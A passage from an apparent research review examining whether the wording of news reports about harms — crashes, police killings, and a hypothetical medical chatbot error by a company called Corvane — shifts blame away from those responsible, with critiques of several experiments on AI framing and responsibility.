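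Von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025), in *Language Matters*, repeated the experiment with 1,537 people in Germany. The first version, based on typical German reporting, read "A pedestrian was fatally injured by a car." The driver-focused version read "a driver hit a pedestrian on Talstraße and fatally injured him". The third version also described the driver as hitting the pedestrian, and added that five pedestrians had died in the city that year, that the spot had no crossing and that drivers there often broke the speed limit. Participants had to divide responsibility among the driver, the pedestrian and "other".

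| Answer | Typical report | Driver-focused | Driver-focused with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's share of responsibility | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Pedestrian's share | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Share of other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Readers who thought no penalty was appropriate | 22.2% | 18.1% | 11.5% |
| Readers who would revoke the driver's licence | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |

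Rewording the typical report raised the driver's share of the blame by 4.6 percentage points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, less than half the size of the napkin effect. The rewording made several changes at once, such as replacing "accident" with "collision", so we can't tell which of them caused the increase.

Adding context raised the driver's share by another 6.7 points, but it also changed the facts given to readers. They learned that drivers often sped on that street, and they no longer read that this driver had "overlooked" the pedestrian or that the pedestrian was in the road for unknown reasons. Different facts may also help explain why victim blame fell by only 9% in the German rewording but by 30% in the American one. The American pedestrian-focused report mentioned that the victim wore dark clothing, a detail that von Schneidemesser and Caviola left out of theirs.

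Context slightly reduced blame for the driver in the American experiment and increased it in the German one. So describing a harm as part of a pattern doesn't automatically excuse the person who caused it. Readers might blame Corvane less if they read that no law requires medical tests for chatbots, but more if they also read that most of its competitors ran such tests anyway.

Adding context affected support for policies less than it affected blame. Support for more police checks rose from 65.4% with the typical report to 70.9% with context. Support for a safer street design rose from 66.9% to 72.6%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Context also changed what readers meant by "other" factors. About 65% of explanations from readers of the typical report mentioned factors such as darkness or bad weather, compared with 26% from readers given context, who more often mentioned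 roads and rules.

*Hey Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (Goddard et al., 2019) advises reporters who mention that a pedestrian was outside a crosswalk to check whether there was one to use. Similarly, before writing that the customer in the warfarin case never asked a doctor, a reporter could check whether Tillbrook's app had told him to.

### Police killings

Police forces issue their own accounts when their officers kill someone, which makes these cases a little more like Corvane's. *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) uses captions from American television news from 2013 to 2019 to compare coverage of killings by police and by civilians. A program searched about 467,000 sentences for four structures: passives, nominalizations such as "officer-involved shooting", sentences with no agent, and intransitive verbs such as "died". To keep the comparison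 fair, the study included only civilian killings in which the story named a suspect, since a reporter who doesn't know who fired can't write "X shot him".

About 36% of the sentences on police killings had at least one of these structures, compared with 29% of those on civilian killings. After the researchers adjusted for the victim's characteristics and the television station, the gap was about 7 percentage points overall and 12 in the opening sentences of stories.

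That count includes long passives, which name the officer. Among sentences without an explicit agent, the adjusted gap was only about 3 points overall and 7 in opening sentences.

Moreno-Medina and colleagues then tested the wording on readers. They gave 2,402 American adults a short report of the same real killing, which began with one of four opening sentences. They later asked participants to retell the story and coded about half of the answers.

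| Opening sentence | Retellings in which an officer shot or killed someone | Retellings in the active voice |
|---|---|---|
| "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man" | 92% | 73% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer" | 91% | 59% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting" | 90% | 46% |
| "A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting" | 76% | 38% |

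Compared with the active version, the two "officer-involved" versions reduced the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, or 13%. They also reduced support for penalties from the police department by 7% and for legal penalties by 8%. The passive version that names the officer had no significant effect on any of these measures. Leaving out the doer therefore seems to matter more than using the passive, so changing every passive sentence to active while keeping "officer-involved shooting" will probably achieve little.

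Half the reports included the detail that the dead man "was reportedly armed". This lowered the responsibility readers assigned to the officer by 9 points, as much as the obscure wording did. But it reduced support for punishment much more than the wording did, by 19% for departmental penalties and 22% for legal ones. Obscure wording may lead readers to judge an officer less harshly, but they seem to want a better reason before sparing him a penalty.

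The wording had a smaller effect on views about policing in general. When participants split a hypothetical $100 donation between a group working for police reform and one supporting officers' well-being, the "officer-involved" versions lowered the reform group's share by about 2.5 percentage points.

Moreno-Medina and colleagues found no sign that a station's ownership or its audience's politics explained the obscure wording. It most likely came from the police. Across six departments, vaguer police statements tended to be followed by vaguer news coverage. The retellings suggest that readers then repeat the grammar. If Corvane announces that "a problem arose in testing", a hurried reporter may copy the phrase and her readers may repeat it to friends, without any of them wanting to protect the company.

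### Readers who already know who acted

In the police experiment, wording apparently affected readers even when they knew that an officer had killed the man. People who read that he "was killed in an officer-involved shooting" were almost as likely as readers of the active version to recall that an officer had shot or killed someone. Moreno-Medina and colleagues conclude that this wording changed how people reacted to the information rather than whether they had it. But when the text said the man "died", some readers missed the officer's role altogether.

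Fausey and Boroditsky studied the role of prior knowledge using a well-known televised accident from the 2004 Super Bowl, when Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast. Of the 589 people who took part online, 97% had heard of the incident and 68% had seen the video. Some read that Timberlake "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice", and others read that "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore". Most of them also watched the video during the experiment, either before or after reading.

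Participants divided the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake received 39% of it with the first wording and 30% with the second, while chance received 34% and 43%, respectively. The average fine they proposed for Timberlake was about $89,000 with the first wording and $58,000 with the second, though more than half of all proposed fines, for him or anyone else, were zero. The effect was about the same whether or not people had seen the video before or during the experiment.

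The blame effect was about a third of a standard deviation, compared with half for the napkin story. Knowing who acted might explain the smaller effect, but the story, scale and participants also differed, and the comparison within the experiment found no weakening. The safest reading is that knowing who acted doesn't remove the effect, and nobody has shown how much this knowledge reduces it.

However, Timberlake's fans and critics knew what he had done, while someone can know that Corvane made the chatbot without knowing that the company dropped the medical tests.

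### When an outcome seems settled

The closest experiments to a test of deterministic language measure how people feel about an outcome that looks certain. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people before the 2000 American presidential election and varied how likely a win for George W. Bush or Al Gore appeared. They also asked 203 students about a rise or cut in tuition fees with a low, medium or high chance of happening. People with a stake in the outcome rated it as more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if they didn't want it. People who cared less did not adjust their ratings.

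Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that people can view a restriction more favourably when it is certain to take effect, but less favourably when it is almost certain. They told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some students also read that a new law would definitely introduce the limits, and others that it would do so if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read about no law, those told the law was definite liked the lower limits more, and those told it depended on a vote liked them less, though the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both effects were clear among students who drove often.

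A second experiment, with 258 Americans, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. People cared less about losing the freedom if they thought the ban was certain, and more if they thought it had even a small chance of failing. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India, where it would not affect them.

Kay and colleagues found that people approved of an outcome more as it became more likely, while Laurin and colleagues found a backlash whenever the outcome was less than certain, perhaps because the outcomes they studied took away a freedom. If Laurin and colleagues' finding applies to AI, "AI will take over medicine whatever anyone does" might make people resigned, and "AI will probably take over medicine unless Congress acts" might make them resist. A study that classed both sentences as claims of inevitability could miss both effects.

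Kristin Laurin later tested how people responded to real changes as they took effect. In 2014 San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles, and residents surveyed just after the ban viewed it more favourably than those surveyed just before. The groups had only 29 and 50 people, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) describes two larger tests. When Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers lowered their estimates of how much they had smoked there. Americans, including those who had preferred another candidate, viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably in the three days after his inauguration than before it.

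In those studies, the event itself changed, not its description. They suggest that Tillbrook's customers might object less to a medical chatbot once it is in the app than when the company first proposes it, but not that a newspaper could get the same result by calling the chatbot inevitable.

None of these experiments measured blame either. A person can decide that medical chatbots aren't so bad and still hold Corvane responsible for the bleeding. Someone who thinks such mistakes are bound to happen might blame Corvane more, for failing to look for them. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied how inevitable AI seems and measured whom people hold responsible for a harm. The idea that deterministic language protects developers from blame is therefore plausible but untested. To test it, researchers could give every participant the warfarin story, including the dropped tests,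 and vary only whether the last sentence describes such mistakes as certain, likely or preventable.

### From a person at the scene to a company

Mrs. Smith, the driver and the officer were all present when the harm happened, so someone who reads "the candle toppled" still knows that Mrs. Smith was standing next to it. But "a chatbot told a man on warfarin that he could take ibuprofen" doesn't mention anyone from Corvane. Wording could therefore matter more for developers, because readers have to think of the company themselves and may never have heard of it. The "died" version of the police story is some evidence for this, since it left some readers unaware that an officer had killed anyone.

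Wording could also matter less for AI harms. Toppling a candle starts a fire within seconds, but Corvane cut its tests before the release, and the harm also required Tillbrook's app and the customer's question. Readers might find Corvane's part too remote to blame, even if the reporter makes the company the subject of the sentence.

CBS, which broadcast the Super Bowl show, was the only company that participants could punish in any of these experiments. The wording did not affect how much they would have fined it. Neither version of the story mentioned CBS, so this result provides little evidence about whether naming a company matters. But it shows that people can punish a visible individual more without punishing the company behind him less, at least when they set each fine separately. Harsher judgments of a chatbot might likewise leave judgments of its developer unchanged.

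Real disputes also include more than one account. Fausey and Boroditsky's students read only one account, a single paragraph long, so it would be a mistake to apply their 36% difference in payments to a jury award. In a lawsuit over the warfarin advice, jurors would spend days hearing one lawyer describe what Corvane did and another describe what the chatbot produced.

"Hit by a car" is probably the closest match to "a chatbot told a man". Both phrases mention a machine and leave out the people responsible for it. The German result suggests that naming those people can raise their share of the blame by a few points. But nobody thinks a car decided to hit a pedestrian, so people don't blame the car instead of its driver. A chatbot answers questions in fluent sentences, and some people do blame it, as the mock jurors did. Only experiments with AI stories can show whether blaming the chatbot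 reduces the blame placed on its developer.

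## Experiments that reword stories about AI

Several researchers have given people differently worded stories about AI and asked whom they hold responsible. Some found that readers blame an AI system more when the text describes it as an agent. There is much weaker evidence that readers then blame the company less, which is the effect that matters for Corvane.

### Dr. A.I.

The closest test used a story much like the warfarin case. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) had students read about Health A.I., a company whose medical chatbot, Dr. A.I., recommends a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people go to hospital and one dies. In the agentive version, the chatbot "tried to provide accurate, tailored medical advice" but "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version,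 which presents the chatbot as a tool, the company "created" a chatbot that "was designed to" give good advice, and the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." Both versions end with the families preparing to sue Health A.I.

The students then rated how responsible the company, the AI and the patients were, each on a separate scale from 1 to 100, so they could give the AI a higher rating without lowering the company's.

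| Average responsibility | Agentive version | Instrument version | All 122 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 | 70.6 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 | 49.5 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 | 42.4 |

The averages barely differ, and the company's is slightly *higher* with the wording that was supposed to protect it.

Petersen and Almor argue that averages are a poor summary here, because many students chose round numbers or extremes. For the AI, 16 students answered 0, 12 answered 50 and 11 answered 100. Their concern is reasonable, because wording that raised some readers' ratings and lowered others' could leave the average unchanged. They therefore used an ordinal model, which uses only the order of the ratings and doesn't assume that moving from 50 to 60 means as much as moving from 90 to 100. The model estimates the odds that a reader's rating is above each possible cut-off. If 60 out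 of 100 readers would rate the company above 70, the odds are 60 to 40. Wording that halved those odds would leave about 43 readers above 70, and the model assumes it would also halve the odds at every other cut-off.

The model also let the effect of the wording depend on how much experience with AI the students said they had:

log-odds of a rating above *k* = *a*ₖ + *b* × wording + *c* × experience + *d* × wording × experience

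Here *b* is the effect of the wording on someone whose experience is scored as zero, and *d* is how much that effect changes as experience increases. Petersen and Almor report that students held the company less responsible after reading the agentive version, in which the AI was the doer (*z* = −2.01), and that this effect was stronger among those with more experience (*z* = 2.42). A *z* above about 2 or below about −2 usually counts as statistically significant. Only the less experienced students held the AI more responsible after reading the agentive version (*z* = 2.13 for the difference that experience made).

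The researchers had expected the wording to have less effect on readers with more experience of AI, but experience apparently increased its effect on how responsible they held the company. They suggest that the more experienced students also came to see the chatbot as the cause, but were unwilling to blame a machine. If so, some of the responsibility taken off the company was not assigned to anyone. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

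### Problems with the result

The signs of the published estimates don't fit Petersen and Almor's description, in which the effect of the wording has the same direction for everyone and grows with experience. In the formula, the effect on a reader with experience *x* is *b* + *dx*. For the company, *b* is negative and *d* is positive, so the effect starts below zero and rises as experience increases. Unless they coded a variable in a way the article doesn't explain, the effect must either shrink while staying negative or cross zero and reverse.

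The two estimates for the AI's responsibility have the same signs as those for the company's. Petersen and Almor report that the agentive version raised the AI's rating among less experienced students and tended to lower it among more experienced ones. If they coded the wording the same way in both models, the less experienced students also held the company more responsible after reading the agentive version. That would fit the averages in the table and mean that the wording helped the company only with some readers. The data are public, so someone could check this fairly quickly.

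The article also gives a *p*-value of 0.036 for a *z* of −2.01, but that *z* corresponds to 0.044. Both *p*-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the mismatch may only be a typing error.

The sample was small, and Petersen and Almor did not calculate beforehand how many people they needed. They checked afterwards that their estimate of the effect size was stable, changing by less than 0.02 over the last fifteen participants. But they did this for the AI's responsibility, not the company's, and a stable estimate can still be imprecise. With 57 students in one group and 65 in the other, a simple comparison of averages has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, about the size of the napkin effect that Fausey and Boroditsky found. It would usually miss a much smaller difference.

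Based on the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect of the agentive wording on the company's rating runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 11. A fall as large as the napkin effect, which would be about 11 points, is therefore unlikely, but a fall of 4 or 5 points, similar in relative size to the effect in the German study of crash reports, remains possible.

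Petersen and Almor recruited 157 students and excluded 35 for not finishing or for remembering the story badly. Some of the 35 did not seem to realise that an AI was involved. Excluding people who didn't read the text is sensible, but wording can also affect what people remember. In the police experiment, for example, some people who read "died" missed the officer's role. If one version of the story was harder to remember, the exclusions could have made the two groups different. It would help to know how many of the 35 had read each version.

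The students were mostly in their first or second year and, on average, rated their experience with AI at about 20 out of 100. The study therefore provides little evidence about programmers or people who have since used chatbots every day for years.

The two texts also differ in more than grammar. Only the agentive version calls the recommendation an "error", and only the instrument version mentions "the company's data". Both mention the lawsuit, which could remind all readers of the company and shrink any difference in their responses. Neither describes a decision like Corvane's to drop its medical tests, so the experiment compares two descriptions of a chatbot rather than a description of a chatbot with a description of a company's choice.

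### An AI called Tony

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports an earlier set of studies that changed how human the AI seemed. Joo collected the data in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In Study 1, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as a photo program that labelled a man's African American friends as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind the AI had, then divided responsibility among the programmer (40% on average), the company (35%), the government (17%) and the AI (8%). People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. Joo did not vary the text in this study, however, so people already inclined to blame the AI may have credited it with a mind for that reason.

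Study 2 did vary the text its 163 participants read. Some read about Tay, an AI that decided the order in which medical workers got a COVID-19 vaccine. The text described Tay as a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked hiking and *Star Wars*. Others read about a program with no name or hobbies. Participants rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. The human-like AI scored 3.03 and the plain one 2.36, a statistically significant difference. The company's rating did not fall when the AI had a personality. It was 6.04, compared with 5.63 for the plain program, a difference that chance could explain.

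Study 3 returned to asking participants to divide up 100%. The 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to small children. In one version, the AI was called Tony, played the guitar and could "make intentional decisions".

| Average share of responsibility | Plain AI | "Tony" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.8% | 10.2% | +4.4 |
| Company | 29.5% | 23.2% | −6.3 |
| Team managing the AI | 31.0% | 30.1% | −0.9 |
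| Programmer | 22.5% | 25.4% | +2.8 |
| Government | 11.2% | 11.1% | −0.1 |

The fall in the company's share was significant at *p* = .045, but only on a one-tailed test, which tests for an effect only in the direction the researcher predicted. On the usual two-tailed test, *p* would be about .09, and the rise in the AI's share would not be significant either.

Joo also changed more than the wording, by telling readers something new about the product: that Tony can make intentional decisions. Someone who believes this might reasonably think that the product deserves more blame. A newspaper that wrote "the chatbot told a man he could take ibuprofen" would not be claiming that the chatbot can make intentional decisions.

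### How a share can fall while blame rises

Joo warns that the results depended on how she measured blame. Participants assigned less responsibility to the company in the two studies that used forced allocation, but not in the study that used separate ratings. Forced allocation can produce this drop by arithmetic alone, because assigning more responsibility to one party leaves less for the others.

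Suppose a reader has a definite opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about how much blame each party in the warfarin case deserves. She reads a neutral report and then an agentive one, which raises her blame for the chatbot from 10 to 35 but doesn't change her other opinions. Another reader starts with the same opinions, but the agentive report also makes him slightly angrier at Corvane.

| Party | Both readers at first | First reader, afterwards | Second reader, afterwards |
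|---|---|---|---|
| Corvane | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| Tillbrook | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Chatbot | 10 | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 125 | 130 |
| Corvane's share | 60% | 48% | 50% |

If the two readers had to divide 100% of the blame in a survey, Corvane's share would fall by 12 points for the first reader, who blames the company exactly as much as before, and by 10 points for the second, who blames it more. A researcher who saw only the shares might conclude that both readers had made the chatbot a scapegoat.

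Joo's figures show the same pattern faintly. If we convert the average ratings from Study 2 into shares, the company's share falls from 30.0% to 29.6%, even though its rating went up.

Arithmetic doesn't fully explain the results of Study 3, though. The AI gained 4.4 points, so the other parties had to lose 4.4 between them. If each had lost in proportion to its share, the company's share would have dropped by about 1.4 points, but it dropped by 6.3. The extra 4.9 points might be real scapegoating, perhaps because a company is a more distant target than a programmer. But with 101 participants, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

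The same problem appears in reverse when researchers take the AI off the list of parties to blame. In the mock-jury experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, one juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was removed, she assigned 12% to the victim, 47% to the deployer and 41% to the user, almost exactly in proportion to their original shares. All three shares rose, but she may not have changed her mind about anyone.

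This is why Nguyen and colleagues give a wide range, 27% to 73%, for how often the AI's share of fault moved to the user or victim. The higher figure counts every response in which the user or victim had noticeably more fault than before. The lower figure counts only responses in which the user's or victim's share rose by more than proportional growth would produce.

Jurors disagreed about whether the chatbot's fault replaced its maker's, and averages would hide this. Some thought it did. One of them assigned 65% of the fault to an AI that had deleted business data, explaining that the company wasn't directly involved in the deletion. Others traced the fault back to the company. One participant reasoned that if a machine cannot be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

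Forced allocation is the right measure for predicting the verdicts of American juries that apply comparative negligence, because those juries have to divide fault into percentages. But a real jury can't assign a percentage to the chatbot. If Corvane's share falls only because the chatbot is on the list, the drop is weak evidence of what Corvane would have to pay.

### Newer and larger tests

Petersen has continued this work with eye-tracking, which records where readers look and for how long. Readers tend to slow down or look back when a word doesn't fit what came before. Verbs such as "understand" normally go with living subjects, so a reader who finds "the AI understands" easy may be treating the AI as something alive. Petersen (2025) reports in *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* that agentive wording made such verbs easier to process when an AI was the subject. It also led readers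 to hold AI systems more responsible for both good and bad outcomes.

The dissertation's summary does not list lower responsibility for companies among its main findings, but an abstract for a talk on the eye-tracking work, Petersen's *The Effects of Anthropomorphic Linguistic Framing on the Online Sentence Processing*, reports that all participants held the company less responsible. The abstract describes this result in nearly the same terms as the 2025 article and comes from the same researcher, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication. The eye-tracking results also don't measure blame directly, since a reader can get used to "the AI understands" within a page and still hold the company responsible.

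Results on other topics are mixed. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* described an AI as either an artist's tool or an artist, and participants gave it more responsibility for the art when it was described as an artist. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* found no significant effect of narrative framing alone, although it mattered whether the adviser in the story was a person or an AI.

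The largest recent test, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), found that changing the wording had almost no effect. It analysed responses from 815 Americans with no background in computer science. Most of them read seven or eight pages of edited news and explanatory articles, either about large language models or about the systems that recommend films and products. The human-like versions stated that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain versions referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The plain articles on recommendation systems often described companies, rather than the systems, as acting. For example, the human-like version described the systems as "strongly influencing" what people buy, while the plain version described companies using the systems to influence it.

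Before and after reading, participants ranked three parties in short stories about harm: the user, the "developer or deployer", and the AI system. Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which here measure how many times more likely the data are if the wording made no difference than if it did. The evidence favoured no effect on the developer's responsibility, both for language models and recommendation systems separately and for the two combined. In the language model groups, the evidence on the user's and the AI's responsibility was inconclusive.

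This is the best evidence so far against a large effect, but it is limited. The articles explained the technology neutrally and did not report the harms that participants later judged. All participants read identically worded descriptions of those harms. The experiment therefore tested whether a general impression of AI carries over to a new case, not whether the wording of a report changes whom readers blame for the event it describes.

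Rankings also don't show how much more responsible a reader thinks one party is than another. A reader who went from thinking Corvane slightly more responsible than the chatbot to thinking it far more responsible would give the same ranking both times. Because developer and deployer are combined, the responsibility readers assign to Corvane can't be separated from what they assign to Tillbrook. In one story a restaurant's chatbot gives wrong answers about allergies, and the restaurant could count as both the user and the deployer.

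Hou and colleagues checked that reading could change people's opinions. Another 97 participants read alarming articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and came away with a much worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. But their rankings of the developer hardly changed, with a Bayes factor of about 3 in favour of no change. So the check shows that a single reading session can change some opinions, but not that this measure of responsibility would have detected a change. One of the articles included a version of the replaceability argument. In it, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't.

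### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to compare a story that attributes a harm to "AI" with one that attributes it to a named lab's decision. Petersen and Almor, Joo, and Hou and colleagues instead varied how human or active an AI system seemed. Leo Marx claimed that the vaguest word hides the most, but this remains untested for AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also concludes that this kind of framing still needs controlled and long-term research.

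Researchers could separate the effect of wording from the effect of facts by varying the two independently. Every participant would read a short article on the warfarin case that names Corvane and Tillbrook at least once. The article would come in three wordings, and half the readers of each would also learn about the shortened tests.

| Wording | Opening sentence | How the article mentions the tests, if it does |
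|---|---|---|
| General | "AI gave a man on warfarin dangerous advice." | "Testing at Corvane lasted three weeks instead of the planned eight." |
| Agentive | "A chatbot gave a man on warfarin dangerous advice." | "Testing at Corvane lasted three weeks instead of the planned eight." |
| Developer-specific | "Corvane released a chatbot that gave a man on warfarin dangerous advice." | "Corvane cut its testing from the planned eight weeks to three." |

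The existing studies suggest several other features:

- Participants should rate each party separately, with different questions for who caused the harm, who deserves blame and who should pay. They could divide up 100% afterwards, so that researchers can see how much the two methods disagree.
- The list should include "AI companies in general". General framing might move blame from Corvane to the whole industry instead of to the machine, and none of the studies above would have noticed.
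- Researchers should treat what readers remember as a result, not as a reason to exclude them. If readers of the "AI" version forget that Corvane existed, that is an important effect.
- Some participants should read about a famous company such as OpenAI, because Masley's argument implies that wording matters less when everyone knows who made the product.
- A question about whether the law should require medical tests, repeated a week later, would show whether any effect reaches policy and whether it lasts.

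The experiment would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two wordings requires about 390 people per version, or some 2,350 for all six. Testing whether the wording's effect depends on knowing about the shortened tests would take at least twice as many. Researchers should also publish their analysis plan in advance, because with several parties, questions and models, at least one result will probably look significant by chance.

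If readers of the "AI" version blamed Corvane less even when they knew about the tests, critics would have good evidence that the wording itself protects developers. If the wording made no difference but learning about the tests raised blame a lot, reporters could focus less on which noun comes first and more on finding out what the company did before the release. If the wording mattered only when the article left out the tests, readers would be using the grammar to guess at missing facts, and a reporter could largely fix the problem by adding one sentence about the tests.

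## Experiments that change who or what caused the harm

Several experiments change the facts of a story as well as its wording. Some replace an employee with an algorithm, others make the machine more independent, and one tells people what the developer did before it released the product. These experiments can't show whether wording matters, but they help show which facts make people blame a company more or less.

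### An algorithm in place of an employee

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies of hiring discrimination. They took the idea from an Amazon program for screening job applicants, which turned out to mark down women's CVs. In most of the studies, participants read about AeonTech, a fictional technology company that hires almost no women. Some read that a human resources specialist had systematically rated women lower than men, and others that a self-learning algorithm had.

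The second study analysed 770 people. Their outrage averaged 61 out of 100 when the algorithm discriminated and 73 when the specialist did. The first 240 participants showed no significant difference, so the researchers recruited more. Adding people until a result appears can produce false positives, but the researchers registered the extension in advance, the result remained significant after a statistical correction, and five further experiments found the same pattern. Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice than the specialist, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage.

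The eighth study analysed responses from 225 men, who read that AeonTech was being sued by women it had turned down and rated the company's legal liability from 0 to 100. The average rating was 49.1 when the algorithm had discriminated and 66.6 when the specialist had.

The question partly explains this large gap. Participants read that the lawsuit required proof of intentional prejudice, and one of the three statements they rated was "The company is liable because it acted out of intentional prejudice". Someone who thinks an algorithm cannot dislike women has a good reason to disagree with that statement. Bigman and colleagues did not ask whether AeonTech should have checked its algorithm, or about legal claims that need no proof of intent. They also don't call the lower outrage irrational.

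So the gap may not carry over to the warfarin case, which is about carelessness. A pharmacist who wrongly told the customer to take ibuprofen would have no bad motive, so replacing her with a chatbot would not remove one.

The company also benefited less from using an algorithm when the questions were about the company. In the third study, participants rated their outrage at AeonTech's hiring practices twice. Before they learned of any discrimination, they were more outraged by the use of an algorithm (24) than by the use of a specialist (11). Afterwards, outrage had risen less for the algorithm, as the researchers predicted, but the averages (65 for the algorithm and 60 for the specialist) did not differ significantly. But when participants in the fourth study compared two companies side by side, they judged the one with the discriminating algorithm slightly less harshly (54 against 60).

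The fifth study's participants were 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms. They were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, but the researchers found no significant difference in how strongly they wanted the company to apologise, investigate itself and try to hire more women. Although a sample of that size could miss a modest difference, those demands are closer to accountability than outrage is.

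### What people learn about the makers

The sixth study is the most relevant to Corvane because it told some participants about the company that wrote the program. The 783 participants imagined that Amazon had used a program called CompNet to choose engineers and that the program had penalised women. Outrage averaged 5.52 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the text did not describe CompNet's maker. It averaged 5.83 when the maker was known as a hostile workplace for women, nearly the same as for a human recruiter (5.85). Outrage fell to 4.96 when the maker was founded and run by women and paid men and women equally.

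Information about the makers therefore raised or lowered outrage, and the favourable information had the larger effect. This suggests that naming the developer doesn't always make people angrier. A report that described Corvane as a company founded by doctors might protect it, even if those doctors cancelled the medical tests. However, the questions were about the program's behaviour, so we don't know how much participants blamed its makers.

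### When customers forgive the brand

In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) studied what consumers think of a brand after an error harms people. In one experiment, an electronics retailer had run a charity advertisement that called Covid-19 "the Chinese Virus". Participants could donate some of their $1.50 pay to the World Health Organization through the retailer. They gave 21 cents on average when an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents when managers had.

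The algorithm did not always help the brand, though. Four other experiments each compared two kinds of algorithm or task. In this table, a higher number means a better opinion of the brand.

| Error | Algorithm to blame | People to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Bad investments, by an unnamed algorithm | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| The same, by an algorithm called Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive posts on Twitter, chosen by an algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
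| The same, chosen by a "machine learning" algorithm | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| University applicants' test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| University applicants' personalities | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Clothes chosen without talking to the customer | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Clothes chosen together with the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 |

In the first row of each pair, people thought better of the brand when an algorithm made the error than when a person did. In the second row, this advantage disappeared, and people thought worse of the university when an algorithm misjudged applicants' personalities than when employees did.

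Corvane should expect little leniency, because a medical chatbot uses machine learning, talks with customers, and often has a name. It might help Corvane a bit that whether two drugs are safe together is a fairly objective question. Srinivasan and Abi collected their data before ChatGPT was released, so people's ideas about what an algorithm is may have changed since then.

In a further experiment, participants read that an algorithm's mistake had caused a fault in Fiat Chrysler's cars. They thought better of the company if it then promised more technological supervision (4.71) than if it promised more supervision by managers (4.13). Srinivasan and Abi conclude that marketers should not publicise human supervision after an algorithm's error. This may be sound marketing advice, but a company that followed it would tell customers less about who was now answerable for the algorithm.

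### Why human traits helped one company and hurt another

The result for Charles seems to contradict Joo's, in which the company's share of responsibility fell when the AI had a name and a personality. In both accounts, people blame a human-like AI more. Srinivasan and Abi's explanation is that people treat Charles somewhat like an employee, and a brand suffers for its employees' mistakes, whereas Joo's is that blame for the machine replaces some of the blame for the company.

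The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. Someone might assign a smaller share of the blame to an investment company and still like it less for letting Charles handle customers' money. Srinivasan and Abi never asked how much blame the company deserved. One of their experiments measured responsibility, but only that of the algorithm or employees who made the error.

The method of measuring blame probably matters too. In Joo's study, the company's share of the blame fell only when participants had to divide blame among the parties, so her separate ratings of each party don't conflict with the result for Charles.

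In their seventh study, Bigman and colleagues also tested the effect of human traits. Describing AeonTech's algorithm as "just like a human being", with tastes and opinions of its own, raised its perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage averaged 52 either way. The researchers suggest that seeing more prejudice made people angrier while the human traits made them more forgiving, and that the two effects cancelled out.

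The effect of the name Charles is also somewhat unclear. Participants rated the source of the error about as human with the name (4.26 out of 7) as without it (4.15), so they may have disliked the company for some other reason, such as giving a cosy name to a program that lost people's savings. Researchers could resolve much of this by asking the same participants what they think of the brand and, separately, how much they blame it.

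### Machines that act on their own

If blame for a machine replaces blame for people, the people in charge of a machine should be blamed less when it is more independent. Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, tested this with short accounts of accidents in factories, hospitals and other places. In one, a metal rod impaled a car worker's shoulder as he repaired a conveyor belt. The accounts were identical except that some called the equipment an "autonomous robot" and others called it a "machine". This difference falls between a change of wording and a change of facts, since "autonomous" implies that the equipment can act without instructions.

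In the first study, 145 people rated the blame of the robot or machine separately from that of the manager responsible for safety. They blamed the robot more than the machine, by 0.29 points on a 7-point scale, but blamed the manager about equally in both cases. The estimated difference for the manager was 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15), so any protection the label gave the manager must have been tiny.

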